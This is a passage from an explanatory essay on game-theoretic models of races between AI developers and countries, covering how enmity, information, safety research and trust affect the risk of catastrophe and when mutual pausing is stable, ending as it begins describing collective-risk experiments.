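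A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so a large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

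Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose also that all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
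- The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting for as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when the two are equal, which gives the equilibrium level of safety:

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, teams take full precautions (s = 1). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If all of them chose complete safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2. No team can reach that outcome alone, because a team that took full precautions while the others cut corners would probably lose.

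With two teams and the same enmity, the formula gives complete safety and no disaster. The number of teams matters because a team's recklessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning therefore has less to fear from its own carelessness than a team with an even chance. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk, because losing to a rival is then less bad. With five teams, the risk falls from 60% to 20% if e falls from 1 to 0.5.

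Extra competitors also make the race more dangerous in a more recent model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In an illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% comes from a worked example by forecasters, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures.

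Both models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this some support, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. But it says only that careful companies "may" be at a disadvantage. Where a precaution also makes a product more reliable, a company could take it without falling behind.

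### What rivals know about each other

One might expect a race to become safer as the teams learn more about it. Armstrong and colleagues found that learning more can make it more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
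| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability can adjust its precautions to it. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team can win only by taking risks. Disaster is therefore likely only when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. This becomes less likely as teams are added, so more teams can even make the race safer if skill matters enough. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

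When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and each team regards losing as no better than a disaster. The second team will then give up all its precautions if that lets it win. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its own safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. This can happen whether both teams are very capable or both are weak.

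The last column of the table shows that public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. If enmity is low and skill counts for little, a weak team that knows only its own skill may take a large risk to beat a rival, when public knowledge would have shown it that the rival was far ahead. Ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge in this model, but it is hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they would need for an agreement.

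Their result on public information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which luck also affects who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states that know they are close have less reason to do it. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a race is highly decisive. In their main example, with high enmity, public information becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning, on a scale where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44.

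Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the American government that it had underestimated its rival. The United States then prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite in January 1958. The race to build intercontinental missiles went differently, because neither side could see what the other had. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up, but the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases hardly test the model, since many other things were happening between the two countries.

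AI companies fall between the public and private cases. Anyone can compare their released models, and those from the leading companies have recently been very close. But companies can keep their strongest systems private for months. If a small lead were enough to win the race outright, frequent public comparisons between near-equals would be the dangerous case in both theoretical models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's system can cause one too, teams take even less care, because the world's safety depends only partly on each team's precautions, but those precautions slow the team down just as much.

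### When the disaster cancels out

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* weigh the danger, so they usually keep some precautions. In the race described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), by contrast, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work humans can.

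Here is a simplified version of the argument, which leaves out the cost of building the system. Two developers each have a system that they could deploy. Whoever goes first wins a prize worth V if the system works, and the other developer gets S. The system has a probability p of causing a disaster, which would cost each of them D. A developer that expects its rival to deploy if it waits has two options:

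Deploy first: (1 − p)V − pD

Let the rival deploy first: (1 − p)S − pD

The term pD appears in both lines, so it cancels when the developer compares them. Deploying is better than waiting by (1 − p)(V − S), whatever D is. Suppose V = 100, S = 0, p = 0.2 and D = 1,000. Deploying is worth 80 − 200 = −120, and waiting is worth −200. The developer deploys, although both developers could have had zero if neither had deployed. If D were a million, deploying would still be better by 80.

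Tan's full model adds an investment cost, I, which only the first developer to deploy pays. It also assumes that the system is more likely to work the more time is spent on safety research, and it treats S as the second developer's share of the prize. The model has two thresholds for the value of the prize. Above the lower one, a developer would rather deploy first than second. Above the higher one, a developer expects to gain from deploying, even counting the risk of disaster. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region" because developers there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

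Suppose a system has an 80% chance of working, requires an investment of 10, and leaves the loser with nothing. If a disaster would cost 1,000, developers race for any prize above 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 262.5. If a disaster would cost 10,000, the threshold for racing is still 12.5, while the threshold for worthwhile deployment rises to about 2,500.

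Tan concludes that the suicide region widens as the potential disaster gets worse. Developers would still deploy for the same prizes as before, but deploying would now be a bad bet for more of those prizes. A planner who counted both developers' losses would require an even larger prize before deploying, 512.5 in the first case.

The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters a little because a developer collects the prize only if its system works. If the chance of failure rose from 20% to 90%, the lower threshold would rise from 12.5 to 100.

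Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy is also afraid to strike. The payoff from waiting is then about zero, and the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking becomes. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a developer, because a disaster caused by its rival would harm it too.

The same reasoning leads Tan to doubt that a "warning shot" or "Chernobyl moment" would end the race. Some people hope that such a limited AI disaster would frighten everyone into cooperating. In the model, the accident may convince developers that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out, so they keep racing. Tan allows an exception if the accident leads governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose, such as through liability or prize-sharing.

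A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of causing a disaster at 20% and its rival's at 30%. Deploying is still worth −120, but waiting is now worth −300, so the advantage of going first grows from 80 to 180. If the developer then concludes from an accident that a disaster would mean a loss of 2,000 instead of 1,000, the advantage grows to 280. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it can give the developers most worried about catastrophe the strongest reason to hurry.

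### What the cancellation depends on

Small changes to the numbers can reverse these results, which depend most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival deploys only with probability q, and otherwise nobody does, waiting is worth −200q in the first example. Deploying is worth −120, so the developer should wait whenever q is below 60%. The size of the disaster now matters, because a larger one raises this threshold. If D is 10,000, the developer should wait unless it is at least 96% sure that its rival will go ahead.

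Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. Yet leading developers have said that they would prefer to stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks commit neither company to anything, but they suggest that a rival's choice to deploy may depend on what it expects others to do. If it does, a high enough risk can restrain both sides in some models, including Fudenberg and Koh's.

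The cancellation also depends on both developers being equally likely to fail. If the rival's chance of causing a disaster is 20%, a developer in the first example should let the rival deploy first once its own chance is above about 27%. When D is 10,000, the cut-off falls to about 21%. So when the potential disaster is very large, even a small difference in safety can determine who should deploy.

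The developers seem to reject the assumption of equal risk. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their companies' efforts by arguing that somebody else's AI would be more dangerous or have worse values. If each of them believes this, the risk of disaster again affects all their decisions, by giving them a reason to hurry. An honest outside comparison of their safety could give at least one of them a reason to wait.

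Tan's game also ends as soon as one developer deploys. If the second developer would deploy its own system regardless, and that system had a separate 20% chance of causing a disaster, going first would raise the total risk from 20% to 36%. Deploying would then be worth 64 − 360 = −296, compared with −200 for staying out. The disaster drops out of the comparison only if a developer's decision changes who takes the risk without adding to it. That may be true if the first AGI lets its owner stop everyone else, but it hasn't been true of the industry so far, since companies keep releasing new models after a rival has moved ahead.

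Finally, the prize must go almost entirely to the winner. The disaster would cancel out of a developer's comparison however the prize was divided, but a more even split would give developers less reason to hurry. If coming second were worth 90 in the simplified example and coming first were worth 100, coming first would gain a developer only 8, which wouldn't justify an investment of 10.

Not everyone agrees that the first AGI would bring such an overwhelming advantage. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. In Gan's scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by only 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two equal competitors would win 55% of the time. Gan chose the 2.5 to reproduce an assumed speed of racing, rather than measuring it from the AI market. Rivals have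 so far caught up with most public advances within months, which is also evidence against a single winner taking everything.

Tan answers that AGI would differ from today's products because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Nobody can tell from the history of chatbots whether this would happen, but believing that the winner will take everything is enough to make developers race, even if they are wrong.

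In Gan's scenario, companies race at full speed only when finishing early improves their chance of winning the prize and the danger falls largely on others. With three companies racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It would fall to 12% if finishing early gave a company no better chance of winning, even though each company would still ignore most of the harm its speed did to the others. It would fall to 33% if the companies still competed for the prize but each took into account the full danger of its own research.

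### When better safety technology doesn't help

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that one obvious remedy, making the technology itself safer, can backfire if it persuades states to deploy something they had considered too dangerous.

In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, which again measures how much a state hates to lose. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without danger, which makes waiting attractive if the rival isn't about to win.

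Stafford and colleagues work through a case with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3), in which one state starts ahead and a well-understood weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster. They look for the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk from the most powerful version. The overall risks in the table follow from their formulas.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
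|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead. If they draw level, both deploy a weaker version. | About 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the other waits. If they draw level, both deploy their most powerful version. | About 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version. | About 17% |

Engineers who reduced the risk of each attempt from 22% to 16% would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. The states change their behaviour at risks of roughly 20% and 17%. Below 17%, further safety work lowers the overall risk because the states cannot become any bolder. But even if it cut the risk of each attempt to 5%, the overall risk would be about 5%, slightly higher than when the technology was dangerous enough to make both states wait.

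This effect, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risk with it, is called risk compensation. In the states' race, the benefit disappears because each state takes more risk and expects its rival to do the same.

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals may already be using their riskiest version, so making it safer doesn't tempt them to change versions. When rivals are less hostile, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest making a weaker version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it over a more powerful one.

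Safety research loses less of its value in Gan's model, where companies are already racing. In one case, better safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they race faster in response and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety research still reduced the risk, as one would expect from Stafford and colleagues' finding about states that already deploy their most powerful technology. Whether safety work on AI backfires therefore depends on whether fear is currently stopping anyone from deploying, since otherwise there is little restraint for the work to undo.

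Close races are not always the most dangerous in the two-state model. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if enmity is high and the state behind is still fairly capable, the shared risk falls when that state catches up. While it is behind, its best hope may be to gamble on technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely. If it is too far behind to win even by gambling, it gives up, which also makes the race safer.

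*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Here too, people were more likely to take the unsafe option when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what the opponent had just done. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the result shows that losing tempts people to gamble, but not how they would behave if the gamble could also ruin their opponent.

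## Can holding back be in each party's own interest?

Tan's developers race because each assumes the other will deploy. If each would wait if it trusted the other to wait, the race is a stag hunt, and assurance may be enough to stop it. Assurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would deploy even if it knew the other would wait. Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games describes the race.

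### A crowd on thin ice

In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, objected to the usual comparison of AI development to an arms race. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains, but a side that stopped would lose. Still, one side could in theory get ahead and win. With advanced AI, Grace points out, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a side can lose by rushing.

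She suggests picturing a crowd on thin ice instead, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice and drown everyone, Bob may sprint anyway, and less carefully.

Someone who walks across thin ice instead of running puts less strain on it, which helps if the ice can hold one runner but not two, but not if Bob would break it by running alone. Grace lists several factors that determine what a party should do, including how much safety it gains by going slower, how bad it is to come second and how others respond. Most of the disagreement between the formal models described below comes from another factor on her list, how much the danger rises when one more party speeds up.

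### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, has argued that nobody can get out of the race. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to build weapons, leave them unused, and retaliate if attacked. Ash thinks building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival builds it in secret and can control it, a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

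A philosophy teacher quotes and answers this argument in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post from August 2026. In the post's model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, each gets 0. If one side builds first, there is a probability p that it can't control its system and both sides suffer a disaster of size D. Otherwise, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

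The table gives one side's expected payoffs when W is 100 and D is 900.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| You build, rival pauses | 50 | −100 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| You pause, rival builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5%, you do better by building whatever your rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, you still do better by building if your rival builds, but if your rival pauses, you would rather pause too. That is a stag hunt. The change comes at the point where building alone is worth nothing on average:

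p = W/(W + D)

In the example this is 10%. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only for someone who thinks a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so the post concludes that an agreement to hold back could be stable given their estimates.

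W is the harder number to defend. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* objected that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. With Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, W is 1,360 years and D is 40, which gives the same 97% threshold as his own calculation. If people would also get these longer lives when a rival won, both sides would prefer that both build rather than both pause. The post calls this case Deadlock, and neither side would then want an agreement to pause.

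The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because if your rival is pausing, there is no race to lose. But Ash's fear of losing still affects how much trust a pause requires. With a 20% chance of disaster and the payoffs in the table, pausing is the better choice if you think the chance of your rival building is below about 56%. If losing were as bad as a disaster, that chance would have to be below 20%. The possibility of a rival working in secret, as Ash imagines, would make someone doubt that the chance is that low. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

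Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They start from the premises of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage and that countries care most about survival. They argue that, if these premises hold, a race risks both war between great powers and loss of control of the technology, and that the danger grows with the size of the advantage.

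### Pacing the frontier

Companies can slow down as well as build or pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). Meanwhile, safety research and institutions improve, and the level of capability they can make safe, called the safety threshold, rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

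A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits rise at rate α as its own capability grows and fall at rate β as its rival's grows. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, with time in years, and that the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10% a year. If both pace, keeping exactly level with the safety threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no risk. Racing adds five percentage points of growth in return for a yearly chance, λ, of losing everything. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as well as joint racing when:

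λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With these numbers, the firms should prefer to pace together once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

But a firm can't choose what both firms do. If both slow from full speed to half speed, each loses only five points of growth, because it gains ten from its rival's slowdown. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up all fifteen. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium at hazards where both firms would earn more by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

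| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle region, what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other, as in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, one firm starts slightly ahead. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces with it, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

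In the top region, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Only the leader's system is above the threshold, so slowing down removes the danger until the rival catches up. A firm that is tied with a racing rival can't remove the danger this way, because the rival would keep advancing the frontier.

The firms also have to start close enough to the safety threshold. If the frontier is already far above it, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race. In this model, pacing is easier to begin early than to resume after a long race.

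Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed to stay safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the example's two cut-offs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can lead cautious states to deploy it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also use better safety research to go faster, but while they are pacing, they go only as fast as that research allows.

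### Hidden progress

A firm that paces can protect itself by threatening to race if its rival does. The threat is less effective if the rival can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms whose progress becomes visible only when they deploy a model, after a fixed delay. If one firm starts racing, it gains a lead before the other can respond, and it keeps that lead even if both race from then on.

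The higher the hazard, the longer the delay in detection that pacing can survive. In the example above, if firms discount future profits by 15% a year, the formula gives a maximum delay of about six months at a hazard of 5.5%, one year at 6% and just over three years at 8%. Above 15%, pacing can survive any delay, and below 5% it fails even if rivals detect everything quickly. AI companies can keep their best models private for months, so on these made-up numbers secrecy would prevent pacing only if the hazard were barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. However, the model assumes that a system creates no risk until its owner deploys it. A system that could escape or help build its successor would be dangerous before then.

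Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving an outside inspector, called an embedded evaluator, access to the company similar to an employee's.

Seeing a rival clearly is not enough if you doubt that it would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Where both firms would stop if they could rely on each other, Fudenberg and Koh find three levels of trust:

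- With low trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and either is an equilibrium.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

When trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make firms less likely to stop. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival stop first, and if both reason this way, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

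### If the rival races anyway

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If they choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

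A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16. If c is above 16, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where each does best if both stay careful.

Yet mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is. Once its rival has accelerated, a country will lose c whatever it does, so slowing down lowers its payoff by 16 without reducing that loss. The disaster cancels out for the same reason as in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, a country would slow down alone if its own acceleration added more than 16 to the shared loss.

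They also consider a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose accelerating against a careful rival still gains a country 16 but c is only 10, so cheating gains it 6 more when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, being careful is worthwhile if it earns a country at least about 0.7 more per round than accelerating would. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant. But faster development may bring in more money before AGI arrives, in which case the interim earnings favour racing.

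In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach the more hopeful result that a country does better by pausing, even when its rival races, if losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). P is a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

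If s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, a country pauses in response to a pausing rival when:

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

It pauses even against a racing rival when:

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

The advantage gained by racing is B = (1 − s)/σ. A larger σ means more technological uncertainty, so the winner depends less on who is ahead or going faster. The table gives the thresholds for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

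| Chance of winning if both choose the same | Pauses if the rival pauses, once C reaches | Pauses even if the rival races, once C reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 17.7 |

The table contains all four "strategic worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. If the countries are equally matched and C is below 1.6, both race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, both would pause if each trusted the other to, but may race otherwise (Trust). Above 8.9, both pause whatever each expects the other to do (Safe Harmony). If one country has a 95% chance of winning, it pauses whatever the value of C, while the country behind races if C is below 3.9 (Subversion). Above 3.9, both pause.

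In this model, a country can rationally pause while its rival races because it can still win. If the two are equally matched, the one that pauses has an 18% chance of winning, and no disaster follows if it does, so its pause reduces the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If σ is halved to 0.05, the pausing country's chance of winning falls to about 5%, and the cost at which it would pause rises from 8.9 to 53.

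The "pause" in the model is closer to slow and very careful development, because a country that had really stopped building superintelligence could not win the race to build it. The model's results on unilateral pauses are therefore weak support for a complete moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when someone wins, though they acknowledge that a losing country might go on to build its own system, which would change both the risk and the best strategy.

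They argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more costly, citing opinion polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that year. This is evidence of growing concern, but C is the cost of a disaster relative to the value of winning, so it may not rise if governments also come to care more about winning.

These models give different answers about the effect of a worse disaster mainly because they make different assumptions about what a lone pause does to the risk:

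| Model | Effect of pausing alone on the risk while the rival races | Would a bad enough disaster make a party pause alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | None, because the rival's system is equally dangerous | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | None, because one country's acceleration brings the full cost | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The risk falls for a while if the party that slows down is ahead | A leader would slow down for a while |
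| Roussel and colleagues | The risk falls, because the careful country may still win | Yes |

A party should weigh what it gains by racing against the danger that its own racing adds. If its rival will create the same danger anyway, the party's racing adds none, so even the risk of human extinction gives it no reason to stop alone. If its racing adds even a little danger, a large enough disaster outweighs the gain. A party can add a great deal of danger when its rival is pausing and none when its rival is racing, so the risk of a large disaster can keep both parties in a joint pause without giving either a reason to stop racing first.

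When several companies build AI, their risks may well add up, since each new system can fail or fall into the wrong hands. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include such accumulating risks and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In reply to a commenter's question about the August 2026 post, the post's writer similarly said that if a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause a disaster, then at high enough risk each side does best to pause, regardless of what the other does.

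### Is a rival bound to race?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

| Payoff to one country | At first | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
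| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step reflects several dangers that a race would increase. One is that AI escapes human control. Others would remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. For example, a country might attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because learning that a system is dangerous helps only if someone can then stop developing it.

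In the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that being first may not let a country dominate the others. Rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project, and a small lead might bring little military advantage. In the third step, they add what countries could gain by working together, such as shared safety methods and a lower risk of war. The result is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by cooperating if the others do too.

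The first step leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since racing still has the higher payoff whether the other country holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the extra danger only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If they had reduced the payoff from racing alone by two points to reflect this, the first step would have been enough to produce a stag hunt. Because they didn't, their conclusion depends on the prize being smaller than people think and on cooperation being worthwhile.

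They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and they argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, by persuading the rival that it is in danger or that mutual restraint is impossible, so a country that races because it expects its rival to do so may help cause the race.

In 2025 they saw little sign that a full race between countries had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were available to anyone. Tan, however, thinks the race is under way. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that rivals respond to each other, a country should consider how its own choice will affect theirs. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, a country gains 16 by accelerating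 if its careful rival stays careful, but nothing if the rival then accelerates too, and c is still subtracted from both countries' payoffs.

### Do private and public interests diverge?

Some people doubt that there is much of a collective action problem. They accept that competition speeds up AI progress, but deny that progress is much faster than would be best for society. If roughly the same speed is best for a company and for the public, there is little for an agreement to correct.

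One reason they give is that developers bear a good deal of the risk themselves. A catastrophe would kill a company's executives or destroy its business, so developers have a reason not to be reckless. They also share in the benefits of AI that works. Another reason is that some pressures make progress too slow. Export controls, tariffs and heavy regulation delay new medicines and cheaper goods for people all over the world, while the politicians who impose the rules get the credit at home.

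This view is most plausible if delay would do little to make AI safer, because society would then gain little from a slower pace and sick people would lose by waiting. Carlsmith estimates that a person gains from waiting only if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points a year. That is a modest requirement, but safety work might not meet it. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by building it could reasonably believe the current pace is about right.

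The claim that developers bear the risk themselves is weaker. A company has a reason to avoid adding to a danger it shares with the whole world, but its rivals' behaviour determines the rest of that danger. Being slightly ahead can also mean large profits instead of bankruptcy, so even an executive who fears for their own life may accept a small extra risk to the world for a large private gain. Grace similarly argues that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or fortune.

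Companies can also agree with each other and still disagree with the public. In the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms prefer racing at any hazard below 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that these firms count only lost profits, and that firms which also counted some of society's losses would be easier to restrain. At a hazard of 4% a year, two racing firms would have about a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster within ten years. Neither firm would want an agreement to slow down, though the public might.

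People who doubt that interests diverge have argued that if AI companies wanted everyone to slow down and raced only because their rivals did, they should be lobbying for limits on the whole industry. For some time, few people could point to such lobbying. Its absence was not conclusive, because a company could want a year or two of extra safety work just before building a very powerful system without wanting a general slowdown now.

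The evidence shifted in September 2026, when Amodei called for slowing AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support. This is roughly what one would expect of companies in a stag hunt, but voicing support requires a company to give up much less than a binding limit would. Critics of government intervention also warn that it could mainly protect the leading companies' profits, which would give those companies a reason to favour a slowdown even if they did not fear a catastrophe.

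## Does fear of a shared loss stop people from free-riding?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when racing becomes dangerous enough, but they calculate perfectly and know exactly where the danger begins, and real people may do neither. Experimenters have studied real people by giving a group money and warning that everyone will probably lose it unless the group pays enough to prevent a disaster. Most of these experiments are about climate change, though a few exercises simulate an AI race directly.

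### Six players and a climate account

Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the researchers spent the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the group.

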